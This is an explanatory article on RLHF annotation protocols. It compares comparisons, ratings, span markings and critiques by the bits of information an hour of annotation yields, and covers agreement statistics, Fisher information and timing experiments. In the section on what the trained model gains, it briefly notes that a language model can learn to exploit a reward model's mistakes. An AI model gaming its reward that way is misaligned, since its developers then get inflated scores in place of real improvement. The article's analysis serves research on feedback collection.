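# How much information an hour of human annotation yields under simple and rich feedback protocols

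## What do human annotators do, and what makes feedback simple or rich?

A large language model is first trained to predict text, and that training alone leaves it prone to unhelpful, misleading or unsafe answers. Developers therefore add further training stages, and for one of them they pay people, called annotators, to judge the model's answers. An annotator typically reads a user's request (the prompt) and one or more answers from a model, then picks the better answer, rates an answer on a scale such as one to five, or marks a sentence as false. Many thousands of these judgments become training data.

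Human annotation is expensive. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes developers spending hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars on it, and buying data that they never use in a final model. Language models now supply some of the judgments, but *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025. How much a developer learns from an hour of a specialist's time depends in part on the feedback protocol, meaning the full specification of what annotators see, what they are asked to do and which answers they can give.

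### From judgments to a trained model

The best-known use of such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT in the usual three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the language model learned to imitate them. Contractors then ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts, as a single number, how good people would find an answer to a given prompt. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that its answers scored higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior.

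Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) removed the middle step in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO). They showed that an answer's score can be rewritten in terms of the language model's own probabilities, roughly as how much more likely the answer has become since training began. Each human choice can then tune the language model directly. The update makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so, and it is larger when the model currently has the pair in the wrong order. The annotator's task stays the same, since DPO and RLHF can learn from the same records.

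Both usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns choices into scores. It gives every answer a hidden score r and makes the chance of one answer beating another depend only on the gap between their scores:

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

Equal scores give a chance of 50 percent. A gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent.

Suppose a user asks, "Who wrote Frankenstein, and when did it first appear?" Answer A is "Mary Shelley wrote Frankenstein. It first appeared in 1831. Her husband Percy drowned in 1822." It gives the year of a revised edition instead of 1818, when the novel first came out, and its last sentence doesn't address the question. Answer B is "Mary Shelley wrote it, and it came out in 1818." If three in four annotators choose B, the odds are three to one, so B's score is ln 3, or about 1.10, above A's. Answer C names the author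 but dates the book only to "the nineteenth century". If C beats A in 60 percent of comparisons, its score is 0.41 above A's and 0.69 below B's. The formula then predicts that B will beat C two times in three, although nobody has compared them. A reward model computes the score from the text itself, so it can also score answers that no annotator has seen.

Comparisons can reveal only differences between scores, because adding 10 to every score changes none of the preference probabilities. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) make this point in statistical terms in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If annotators prefer B to A, both may be excellent or both may be wrong.

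### Nine protocols and one answer

The table shows how answer A is annotated under nine protocols. The ranking also uses answer D, which attributes the novel to Percy Shelley. The verdicts are invented, but the form of each record follows common practice.

| Protocol | What the annotator does | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Approves or disapproves of A | A: down |
| Rating | Scores A from 1 to 5 | A: 3 |
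| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of A and B | B over A |
| Comparison with strength | Places the pair on a scale from −3 (A much better) to +3 (B much better) | A, B: +2 |
| Ranking | Orders A, B, C and D | B, C, A, D |
| Attribute ratings | Scores several qualities of A from 0 to 4 | Correctness 2, relevance 2, clarity 4 |
| Span annotation | Marks the faulty passages of A and names each fault | False fact: word 9. Irrelevant: words 10 to 15 |
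| Written critique | Explains what is right and wrong with A | "Partially helpful. The author is right, but 1831 is the revised edition, and Percy's death is beside the point." |
| Correction | Rewrites A | "Mary Shelley wrote Frankenstein. It first appeared in 1818." |

The first five protocols are simple because the annotator gives one overall judgment per item or pair, however finely graded. The last four are rich because the annotator gives several judgments, marks locations, gives reasons or writes a better text. Real projects mix the two. The HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, for instance, stores both a comparison with strength and a justification of 10 to 50 words.

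A thumbs up or down, or a numerical rating, judges one answer on its own. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) observes that the annotator therefore has to apply the same standard to every item, and that one person's 3 may be another's 2. In a pairwise comparison, the annotator judges each answer against the other. The result can also be used directly in a formula like Bradley-Terry, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this fit, along with simplicity, as the reason comparisons remain so common.

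The comparison doesn't record the reason for the choice. The annotator would also have chosen B over A if they had missed the wrong date and objected only to the sentence about Percy. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as a gap in the supervision, because the record includes the choice but not the qualities that decided it or their relative weight. A reward model has to infer these from many such choices, and it may learn to favor the wrong quality, such as length.

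Recording how strongly annotators prefer a response adds a little information beyond which one they chose. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that, on HelpSteer3, a held-out annotator agreed with the direction of the other annotators' preference 3.65 percentage points more often when that preference was strong than when it was weak. The effect is real but small, and the dataset's makers had already removed the items with the widest disagreement. The extra detail often goes unused. For example, early work at Anthropic collected preferences on an eight-point scale and then, Lambert notes, reduced them to a binary choice before training the reward model.

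Ranking K answers to a prompt produces K(K−1)/2 pairs, but these give less information than the same number of pairs from separate prompts because they overlap heavily. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. When the InstructGPT researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset as though they were separate observations, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they had to process all the pairs from a prompt together.

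Attribute ratings partly identify what is wrong with an answer. InstructGPT's evaluators gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it invented facts or ignored the instruction. A low correctness rating is nearly enough to identify the problem in answer A, because a reader can find the error in fifteen words. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *HelpSteer3* that such a rating is not enough for an answer of several thousand words.

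Span annotation records where an error occurs. In the protocol of Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, annotators mark each error's type, start and end. These boundaries are less precise than they look, because one annotator may mark "1831" and another the whole sentence around it. Wu and colleagues found low agreement on exact boundaries but reasonably high agreement on whether a sentence contained a factual error, so they trained their factuality model on whole sentences.

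Annotators have to write when they give critiques and corrections. For HelpSteer3, annotators wrote between two and ten sentences on each answer, opening with a fixed phrase on how helpful it was. A separate group then rewrote answers using up to three critiques. The researchers left out answers that most annotators had found perfect, which had nothing to improve, and those found not helpful at all, which would have needed writing from scratch. Early on, the editors often ignored the critiques and changed whatever they themselves disliked, and some tasks had to be redone.

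Rich feedback can lose detail when it is converted into training data. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on six kinds of simulated feedback in robot-control and driving tasks, and they entered each correction as a comparison in which the corrected version beats the original. Treated that way, the careful rewrite of answer A gives the reward model only a single choice between two texts, though the pair may be better than most because the texts differ only where A was at fault.

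### How far annotators agree

If two annotators give different verdicts on answer A, at least one verdict is less informative to the developer than it seems. Inter-annotator agreement measures how often annotators give the same verdict, most crudely as a percentage. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin-tossing on a two-way choice. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), agreement ranged from about 65 percent for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85 percent for the most proficient on the easiest. Taking the majority verdict of three annotators tripled the labour and raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent.

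Cohen's kappa is the agreement two annotators reached beyond chance, divided by the most they could have reached beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If chance agreement is 50 percent, InstructGPT's 72.6 percent agreement becomes a kappa of about 0.45. The correction is larger when one rating is much more common than the others. Two annotators who each give a thumbs up to 90 percent of answers at random will agree 82 percent of the time, but their kappa will be 0. For graded scales, the usual quadratic form of weighted kappa counts a disagreement of four points sixteen times as heavily as a disagreement of one.

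Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the disagreement among annotators to the disagreement expected if all their answers were shuffled at random. It works with any number of annotators and with missing answers, and it can also account for how far apart answers are on a scale.

Published agreement values need careful reading because developers often compute them after cleaning the data. For HelpSteer2 (2024), a dataset of attribute ratings, the first round of helpfulness scores had a weighted kappa of 0.465. Kappa rose to 0.706 after the researchers kept only the three closest of up to five annotations per item and the vendor put every annotation through at least two human reviews. HelpSteer3-Preference reports 0.890, after a similar selection and after dropping every item on which even the three closest annotators differed by more than two points. Wang and colleagues credit strict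 recruitment and quality control as well as this filter, but a value computed after such filtering reflects the filter as much as the annotators' agreement. Any estimate of what an hour of annotation yields should also include the time spent on discarded annotations.

Annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong. If they all favour the longer or more confident answer, their agreement will be high, and the reward model will learn to give higher scores for length and confidence. Some disagreement reflects real differences in what people want, which a majority vote removes from the data.

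### Richness against efficiency

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) say in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF faces "a tradeoff between the richness and efficiency of feedback types". They call the problem fundamental, meaning that no method still recognisable as RLHF could fully overcome it.

Casper and colleagues argue that comparisons are cheap to collect but don't show how strongly an annotator prefers an answer. Suppose an annotator always values one kind of answer at 1, and values another kind at 10 in 40 percent of cases but overlooks it and values it at 0 in the rest. Comparisons will favour the first kind by 60 to 40, though the second is worth 4 on average. Ratings would record this difference, but people calibrate them poorly, and they think ratings take more mental effort. Corrections take even more effort and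 depend on the annotator's skill. Language can convey a great deal in a single evaluation, but reward models have trouble learning from it.

Each of these points seems plausible, but the general claim that richness trades off against efficiency rests on one short argument in an appendix, that "richer annotations require more effort". Efficiency also depends on how much information that effort yields. If a critique takes three times as long as a comparison but gives the reward model five times as much information, the critique is more efficient and the tradeoff disappears. Testing for a tradeoff requires a measure of what the annotator's time produced, such as the reduction in uncertainty about what people prefer, and Casper and colleagues do not supply one.

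Researchers disagree about whether comparisons or ratings take less effort. Kaufmann and colleagues write that comparisons are easier to give. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), who built a platform for collecting several kinds of feedback, write in *Uni-RLHF* that ratings can be less demanding. Neither group gives timings with these remarks.

In the times Wu and colleagues reported, how the simple and rich protocols compare depends on what is counted. The same group of annotators worked under both. In the rich protocol they marked the errors in a single answer, and in the simple one they compared four answers to the same question, which makes six pairs. Either task took about six minutes per question, so an hour yielded about ten marked-up answers or sixty comparisons. The simple protocol therefore produced several times more judgments, but both covered the same number of questions. The rich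 protocol took four times as long per answer, six minutes against one and a half. These measures leave out agreement between annotators, which was higher for each type of error than for which answer was better. Wu and colleagues suggest this was probably because the error types had more concrete definitions.

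## How can the information in an hour of annotation be measured?

A developer needs a common unit to tell whether Wu and colleagues' sixty comparisons or ten marked-up answers are worth more. Information theory provides one, which measures how much each record reduces uncertainty.

Entropy measures the uncertainty before anyone answers. If a question has possible answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

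H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and the unit is the bit. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, explains a bit as the information needed to decide between two equally likely alternatives. Four equally likely alternatives take two bits, eight take three, and each further doubling adds one. Lopsided questions hold less. A developer with no idea whether people prefer answer A or answer B faces 1 bit of uncertainty, and a developer who is already 90 percent sure of B faces only 0.47.

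Mutual information measures how far an annotator's answer Y reduces the uncertainty about some fact X:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X given Y) = H(Y) − H(Y given X)

The first expression is the uncertainty about the truth before the annotator answers minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The second gives the same number as the total variety in the answers minus the noise, which is the variety that would remain even if the truth never changed.

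### A comparison with errors

Take two answers that the developer considers evenly matched, so that the fact X (which one is better) holds 1 bit. The annotator picks the wrong one with probability e, and errs equally often in both directions. Once the annotator has picked B, the developer believes with probability 1 − e that B is better. The remaining uncertainty is H(e), the entropy of a two-way question with probabilities e and 1 − e, so the comparison has delivered

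1 − H(e) = 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

The yield falls quickly as the annotator's error rate rises, from 1 bit with no errors to 0.53 bits at 10 percent, 0.28 bits at 20 percent, and zero at 50 percent, where the annotator is guessing at random.

Developers seldom know e, since preferences come without an answer key. They do know how often annotators agree. Two annotators with independent errors agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability a = (1 − e)² + e². Solving for the error rate gives

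e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

InstructGPT's annotators agreed about 73 percent of the time. That implies an error rate of about 16 percent and a yield of 0.36 bits.

| Agreement | Implied error rate | Bits per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% | 0.15 |
| 70% | 18% | 0.31 |
| 73% | 16% | 0.36 |
| 80% | 11% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 5% | 0.70 |

The quantity 2a − 1 equals Cohen's kappa when each option wins half the time. For agreement between 60 and 80 percent, the yield in bits is about three quarters to four fifths of kappa, which gives a quick way to convert published figures.

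Recent datasets fall within the table's range. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports and agreed 71.4 percent of the time, which implies 0.34 bits per comparison. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.50 on law and regulation and 0.35 on the arts, which implies about 0.40 and 0.27 bits. *TaP* (2025) reports human agreement approaching 80 percent on a sample of 300 prompts, which implies close to half a bit.

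The report-writing study treats its 71.4 percent as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of any model trained on the data, but this bound is too low under the independent-error model. A model that always found the better report would match a single expert 83 percent of the time and the majority of three experts 92 percent of the time, because it would disagree with them only when they were wrong.

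In practice, however, annotators' errors are not fully independent, and a shared bias makes agreement overstate the yield. If every annotator always chose the longer answer, the formula would give a full bit, even though the labels would only show which answer was longer.

Differences in taste push the estimate the other way, because the formula counts them as errors. Asking the same person twice removes that problem. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare two chatbot answers to their own past queries, one written with stored facts about them and one without. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and made the same choice 68.0 percent of the time, which implies an error rate of 20 percent and 0.28 bits per comparison. The sample is small, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 0.11 to 0.47 bits. Still, the result suggests that much of the noise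 in comparisons comes from annotators' own inconsistency.

The same participants repeated 73.9 percent of their "much better" choices and 58.6 percent of their "slightly better" ones. By the formula, a slight preference carries 0.13 bits of information, about a third of the 0.38 bits in a strong one. Recording the strength of a preference therefore helps a developer mainly by showing which choices are more reliable.

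*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the more basic objection that annotation responses often represent no genuine preference. In those cases, there is no fact X for the annotator to get right, so 1 − H(e) measures only consistency.

The yield also depends on what the developer already knows. If the developer is 90 percent sure of B before asking, an annotator with a 16 percent error rate adds about 0.14 bits instead of 0.36. Research on teaching robots has long used this fact. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) shows that maximizing expected information favors questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can easily give. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) uses expected information gain to compare types of feedback. In its simulated grid worlds, demonstrations were the best choice early on and comparisons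 were best later, for fine-tuning. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also accounts for the person's effort and the chance that they respond in the requested format.

### A 100-point scale

A rating from 0 to 100 can take 101 values. If annotators used them all equally often, each rating would have an entropy of log₂ 101, or 6.7 bits. This entropy, H(Y), measures the variety in the answers, and mutual information subtracts the noise from it. If an annotator's score is equally likely to land on any point within ten of the right value, those 21 possibilities amount to 4.4 bits of noise, leaving at most 2.3 bits of information. A finer scale increases both the variety and the noise.

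Miller gathered experiments that measured this limit directly. In one, listeners heard a tone and named it with a number. They never confused two or three different tones, rarely confused four, and often confused five or more. As the number of tones rose to 14, the information in the stimulus grew to 3.8 bits, but the information in the answers leveled off at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to telling six tones apart without error. The limit was 2.3 bits in an experiment on loudness and 1.9 bits in one on saltiness.

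The closest match to a 100-point scale was an experiment in which people judged the position of a pointer between two marks. In one version they could answer with any number from 0 to 100, and in the other only with the positions that occurred. Both versions gave about 3.25 bits. Across the one-dimensional judgments that Miller collected, the average limit was 2.6 bits, or six to seven categories.

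Tones and pointer positions are simpler to judge than the quality of a text, so annotators of model outputs will probably do worse. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, tested judgments closer to opinion. They asked 149 people to rate a shop or restaurant on scales of 2 to 11 points and on a 101-point scale, and 129 of them did so again within three weeks. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.94 on the eight- and nine-point scales and at 0.90 on the 101-point scale. If true scores and errors are roughly normal, a correlation of r between repeated ratings corresponds to −½ log₂(1 − r) bits per rating, which gives 2.0 bits for the eight- and nine-point scales and 1.7 for the 101-point scale. These values may be too high, because people can remember their earlier answers and because a habit of scoring everything high raises the correlation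 just as a stable opinion does.

In most of Preston and Colman's tests, scales with two to four points did worst, and scales longer than about seven brought little further gain. They note that the literature has never settled on a best length, citing Garner (1960), who put it above 20 categories, and Green and Rao (1970), who put it at six or seven. These findings are compatible if extra categories add almost nothing but do little harm, because the best length can then exceed 20 even though nearly all of the gain comes by seven.

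A rating's 2 bits and a comparison's 0.36 bits do not show that ratings are better, because the rating's bits concern where one item falls on one person's scale, and some of them describe the person. The data processing inequality, a theorem, shows that converting two ratings into a comparison by checking which is higher cannot add information. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, point out that this makes ratings at least as informative as direct comparisons only if people compare two things by first scoring each one. In their experiments, direct comparisons contained fewer errors than comparisons derived from scores, so people evidently do not compare things this way.

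Asking about several qualities yields more information than a single scale can, but less than the sum of what each quality would yield if judged separately. In another experiment that Miller describes, people located a dot in a square, which takes one horizontal and one vertical judgment. They conveyed 4.6 bits, whereas two separate judgments of position would have given 6.5. Tones that varied in six respects, with five levels of each, gave 7.2 bits out of a possible 13.9. Tones that varied in eight respects, with only two levels of each, gave 6.9 bits out of a possible 8. Coarse judgments of many qualities thus yielded nearly as much information as finer judgments of fewer, which is an argument for yes-or-no checklists.

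However, the experimenters could vary each property of a tone independently, whereas the qualities of a model's answer tend to be correlated. Once an annotator has scored an answer high for correctness, their helpfulness score is easier to predict, so it adds less information.

### How much a marking can hold

Span annotation has by far the largest nominal capacity. An annotator can mark or leave each of the fifteen words in answer A about *Frankenstein*, which makes 32,768 possible markings, or 15 bits. By the same count, marking a 300-word answer gives 300 bits. These figures are upper bounds. An annotator will never produce most of the possible markings, because errors come in phrases and sentences and most text has nothing wrong with it. The exact boundaries of a marking are also largely noise.

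Suppose the 300 words form fifteen sentences, and the developer wants to know which of them contain a false statement. Marking whole sentences reduces the maximum from 300 bits to 15. If one sentence in ten is false, independently of the others, the uncertainty is 0.47 bits per sentence, or 7.0 bits in total. If the annotator catches 70 percent of the false sentences and wrongly marks 5 percent of the true ones, each sentence yields 0.17 bits and the whole answer yields 2.5.

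That is less than 1 percent of the nominal 300 bits, but seven times the yield of a typical comparison. The information concerns a different fact, though, and finding the errors would take much longer than making a comparison.

### Reading time and the break-even rule

An annotator spends part of the time on an item reading the prompt and the outputs, and the rest answering. The reading comes first under any protocol, so a second question about the same item gets it for free. Let an item take time T in total and yield information I, and let an added question take extra time ΔT and bring extra information ΔI. The new hourly yield, (I + ΔI)/(T + ΔT), is higher than the old one, I/T, when T × ΔI is greater than I × ΔT. Dividing both sides by I × T gives the rule:

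ΔI / I > ΔT / T

Adding a question increases the information per hour if it raises the information by a larger percentage than it raises the time. In the two cases below, which use invented figures, the same question takes 15 seconds and adds 0.18 bits to a comparison that yields 0.36 bits.

| | Short outputs | Long outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 20 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Choosing the better output | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
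| Yield of the comparison alone | 52 bits per hour | 4.2 bits per hour |
| Rise in information from the added question | 50% | 50% |
| Rise in time from the added question | 60% | 5% |
| Yield with the added question | 49 bits per hour | 6.1 bits per hour |

The added question raises the yield by more than 40 percent with long outputs, but with short outputs the annotator would do better to move on to the next pair. With long outputs, the question could take up to two and a half minutes before it lowered the yield. This margin matters because some questions take longer when the output is long. An annotator can say how helpful a report was from memory, but has to go back and find its errors to mark them.

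ΔI must count only information that the annotator's first answer did not provide. A question about correctness adds little if the annotator had already chosen the better output on correctness alone. The rule also assumes that another item is available and as informative as the last. When good prompts are scarce, it makes sense to ask more about each one. An added question can also improve the annotator's first answer. For example, an annotator who has to mark false statements before choosing may notice the wrong date in answer A, which they would otherwise have missed.

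T should include all the time the developer pays for. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* each spent roughly half an hour, including the time they took to build a profile of themselves. 87 of them supplied the 673 clear preferences that passed quality checks, or about 15 usable comparisons per hour. At 0.28 bits each, an hour of a participant's time yielded a little over 4 bits and cost the researchers $14.

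### Bits against precision

So far the fact X in a comparison has been which output is better, but a reward model also needs to learn how much better. Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown number such as this. In the Bradley-Terry model, if B beats A with probability p, one comparison carries Fisher information of p(1 − p) about the gap between their scores. After n comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(n p(1 − p)). With a hundred comparisons, it is 0.20 if the votes split evenly, 0.33 if they split 90 to 10, and 1.0 if they split 99 to 1. Liu and colleagues give the version for a reward model that scores texts by their features, where the same factor multiplies the contrast between the two texts' features, so pairs with a nearly certain outcome provide little information.

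Bits and Fisher information can rank the same pairs in opposite order. In the *Frankenstein* example, B beats A in 75 percent of comparisons and C beats A in 60 percent. If votes against the majority count as errors, one vote on B and A gives 0.19 bits about which is better, while one vote on C and A gives only 0.03. Fisher information about the gap is 0.19 for B and A but 0.24 for C and A. These results are consistent because a vote on a closely matched pair gives little information about which is better but more information about the size of the gap.

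The ranking of protocols can also change with the measure used and the score gap between the outputs. Suppose 99 people in 100 prefer one output, which corresponds to a score gap of 4.6, and annotators can rate each output on the same scale with errors that have a standard deviation of 2. A comparison then gives 0.92 bits about which output is better, and a pair of ratings gives about 0.8. But the comparison gives Fisher information of only 0.01 about the size of the gap, while the pair of ratings gives 0.125. For two outputs of equal quality, the comparison gives more Fisher information, 0.25 against 0.125. A developer who compares a strong model with a weak one and a developer who compares two versions of the same model could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about which protocol is best.

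Shah and colleagues derived the error that remains after the best possible analysis of n judgments on d items. For both comparisons and ratings, the error per item grows in proportion to d/n times the variance of a single judgment's noise. Comparisons therefore give a smaller error than ratings if their noise is low enough. The theorem is little use for calculating how low, because it gives only upper and lower bounds on the error for comparisons, and the upper bound is at least 400,000 times the lower one.

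Since p(1 − p) is greatest at 50 percent, methods for choosing which pairs to send to annotators often look for near-ties. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the intuition that these pairs are the most ambiguous and so the most informative. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows that this can go wrong because an even split may mean that two outputs are equally good, or that one is much better in a way that annotators don't notice, such as a subtle falsehood in a fluent answer. Xing models the second possibility by multiplying the true gap Δ by an attention factor β, so that the log-odds of the better output winning are βΔ. Fisher information about Δ then becomes β²p(1 − p). When β is zero, annotators' choices are coin tosses, with a full bit of entropy per choice but no information about quality.

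Because β is squared, doubling attention helps more than doubling the number of comparisons. To determine which of two outputs is better with at most a 5 percent chance of error, Xing's bound requires at least 4 comparisons when βΔ is 1, and at least 14 when annotators pay half as much attention. A protocol that doubled both the time per comparison and the attention would therefore need much less annotation time overall. But Xing proves that many combinations of quality, attention and habit fit the same votes equally well, so a developer needs other evidence to estimate β, such as a set of pairs with planted errors.

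### Counts that overstate the yield

A ranking of nine outputs yields at most 18.5 bits, the log₂ of its 362,880 possible orders, rather than one bit for each of its 36 pairs. Four outputs make six pairs but have only 24 possible orders, or 4.6 bits. The sixty comparisons in Wu and colleagues' hour of annotation came from ten sets of four, so if annotators allowed no ties, even perfect ones could have supplied at most 46 bits.

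Repeated judgments of the same pair also give overlapping information. With an error rate of 16 percent, one annotator gives 0.36 bits about which output is better, two give 0.57 and three give 0.71, so the third adds less than half as much as the first. These figures assume that annotators make errors independently. Additional annotators who share a bias add less, and a hundred comparisons by one person all reflect that person's habits.

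Other records are accurate but irrelevant to the developer's goal. An annotator can report almost without error whether an answer contains a bulleted list. If half of the answers do, each report provides nearly one bit of information, but that information doesn't help a developer who wants fewer false statements. Rich protocols are more prone to this problem than simple ones because they include more questions, and some will be about qualities the developer doesn't plan to change.

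Training can also discard relevant information. A reward model that gives each output a single score can't represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Xing looked for such cycles in about 15,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models, and found more than chance would produce. But ignoring them lost only about 0.003 bits per vote in that dataset.

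### What the trained model gains

The measure closest to a developer's purpose is how much the trained model improves per hour of annotation. It can give different results from both bits and precision. Information about which outputs people prefer should make a reward model more accurate, that is, help it rank more pairs correctly. But Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a more accurate reward model can be a worse guide for training.

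In one experiment, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters was trained against several reward models, with a stronger reward model standing in for human preferences. One of the reward models ranked every pair correctly but gave all outputs similar scores. The others ranked only 59 to 66 percent of the language model's own outputs correctly but spread their scores more widely. The language model improved much more slowly when trained with the perfectly accurate reward model. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to the differences between the scores of the outputs it is likely to produce, so nearly equal scores lead to tiny adjustments.

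Razin and colleagues built the perfectly accurate model by shrinking the differences between the true scores, so it shows what can happen, not what usually happens. Accuracy matters more as training goes on. The true quality of the outputs stopped rising sooner with the less accurate reward models, and it can eventually fall as the language model learns to exploit their mistakes. A combination of accuracy and spread best predicted improvement after one pass through the data. In best-of-N, where the reward model only picks the best of several finished outputs, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

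In a second set of experiments, the most effective reward model differed from one language model to another. An hour of annotation therefore has no fixed yield when measured by model improvement, because the same judgments may improve one model quickly and another slowly. This measure is also the most expensive to apply. A developer can estimate bits and precision from a pilot of a few hundred judgments, but measuring improvement requires collecting a full dataset under each protocol and training a model on each.

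## Do comparisons or ratings yield more per hour?

Shah and colleagues timed both formats in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Each experiment randomly assigned 100 annotators either to compare items in pairs or to give each item a number. The researchers knew the correct answers in five experiments, in which annotators estimated the share of a box that a circle filled, the ages of people in photographs, the distances between American cities, the frequencies of piano notes and the number of misspelled words in a paragraph. In the other two, annotators judged how relevant pictures were to the search query "Internet" and how good the taglines for a healthcare product were.

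To compare the formats, the researchers turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and they counted a tie as half an error. The pictures and taglines had no correct answers, so for those they counted how often annotators disagreed.

In the original results for city distances, comparisons had an error rate of 17 percent and took 84 seconds, while numerical estimates had an error rate of 46 percent and took 305 seconds. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2016), an expanded version of the same work, gives 20 percent and 144 seconds for the estimates. It also revises several other figures, so the table below uses the 2016 results.

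These times cover a whole task, and the two versions of a task required different numbers of answers. Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, reanalyzed six of the experiments and list how many answers each one produced. Dividing the totals for distances gives eight comparisons per person in one version and sixteen estimates per person in the other. The other five experiments also had twice as many estimates as comparisons. Circles were not among the six, so the table's figures for them are based on an assumed 12 pairs from the 25 circles.

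In each cell, the figure for comparisons comes first and the figure for numbers second.

| Task | Answers per person | Error | Median time | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 12 / 25 | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s | 4.9 / 1.4 |
| Ages | 5 / 10 | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s | 4.3 / 1.5 |
| City distances | 8 / 16 | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 144 s | 2.0 / 0.9 |
| Piano notes | 5 / 10 | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s | 1.3 / 0.3 |
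| Misspelled words | 4 / 8 | 40% / 42% | 316 s / 525 s | 0.02 / 0.01 |
| Picture relevance | 10 / 20 | 31% / 35% (disagreement) | 105 s / 185 s | 1.7 / 0.7 |
| Taglines | 5 / 10 | 44% / 42% (disagreement) | 251 s / 342 s | 0.1 / 0.1 |

The last column comes from applying the formula 1 − H(e) to the average error rates. At 17 percent error, one comparison of distances gives 0.34 bits about which distance is longer, so eight give 2.7 bits in 84 seconds, or 2.0 bits per minute. The sixteen estimates convert into eight comparisons worth 0.28 bits each, or 0.9 bits per minute. Comparisons yielded about twice as much per minute. With the figures from 2014, they would have yielded about 270 times as much.

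In all five tasks with known answers, comparisons gave two to four times as many bits per minute as numerical answers, mainly because each comparison covers two items. Each answer took about the same time in either format. For example, comparing two distances took 10.5 seconds and estimating one took 9. In five of the seven tasks, giving a number was quicker than making a comparison.

The tagline task is the closest to judging a model's answers, since annotators had to weigh the originality, clarity and relevance of a piece of writing. Comparisons and ratings tied on this task. The tie is fragile, because annotators in the 2014 version disagreed less under both formats (29 and 31 percent), which would have put comparisons ahead.

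### What a comparison adds and what conversion discards

People can compare two things without first scoring each one, so a direct comparison is a separate judgment with its own errors. If they did score each one first, the data processing inequality would favor ratings, because the comparison couldn't contain more information than the two scores. Someone who sees two circles side by side can tell which is bigger without knowing whether either fills 30 or 40 percent of its box. To rate them, they have to turn an impression into a percentage twice, and the two estimates can err in different directions.

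Rastogi and colleagues tested whether direct comparisons and comparisons converted from scores follow the same distribution. Across all six experiments together, they found a difference with a p-value of 0.003, meaning that chance alone would produce one this large about three times in a thousand. Only the age experiment showed a clear difference on its own (p = 0.001). For distances the p-value was 0.75, so the gap between 17 and 20 percent error could easily be due to chance. Each experiment is small and could miss a real difference. Still, the case that people compare without first scoring depends heavily on the photographs and on the circles, where the gap in error was widest.

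The table also understates the information in ratings, because the conversion discards most of it. It keeps only eight yes-or-no facts from sixteen distance estimates. The estimates themselves rank all sixteen distances, which could take up to 44 bits to record, and show how far apart the distances are.

As a rough calculation, suppose that the true distances and people's errors are both normally distributed. A 20 percent error rate in converted pairs then implies a correlation of about 0.65 between repeated estimates, and so 0.77 bits per estimate. Sixteen estimates give 12.3 bits in 144 seconds, or 5.1 per minute. Under the same assumptions, a direct comparison gives about 0.48 bits about the gap between two distances, which is more than 0.34 because most errors occur on close pairs. Eight comparisons then yield 2.7 bits per minute, about half as much as the estimates. For distances, then,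 comparisons yield more if the developer wants to know which one in each pair is larger, and estimates yield more if the developer wants to know how large they all are, provided that people use the same scale.

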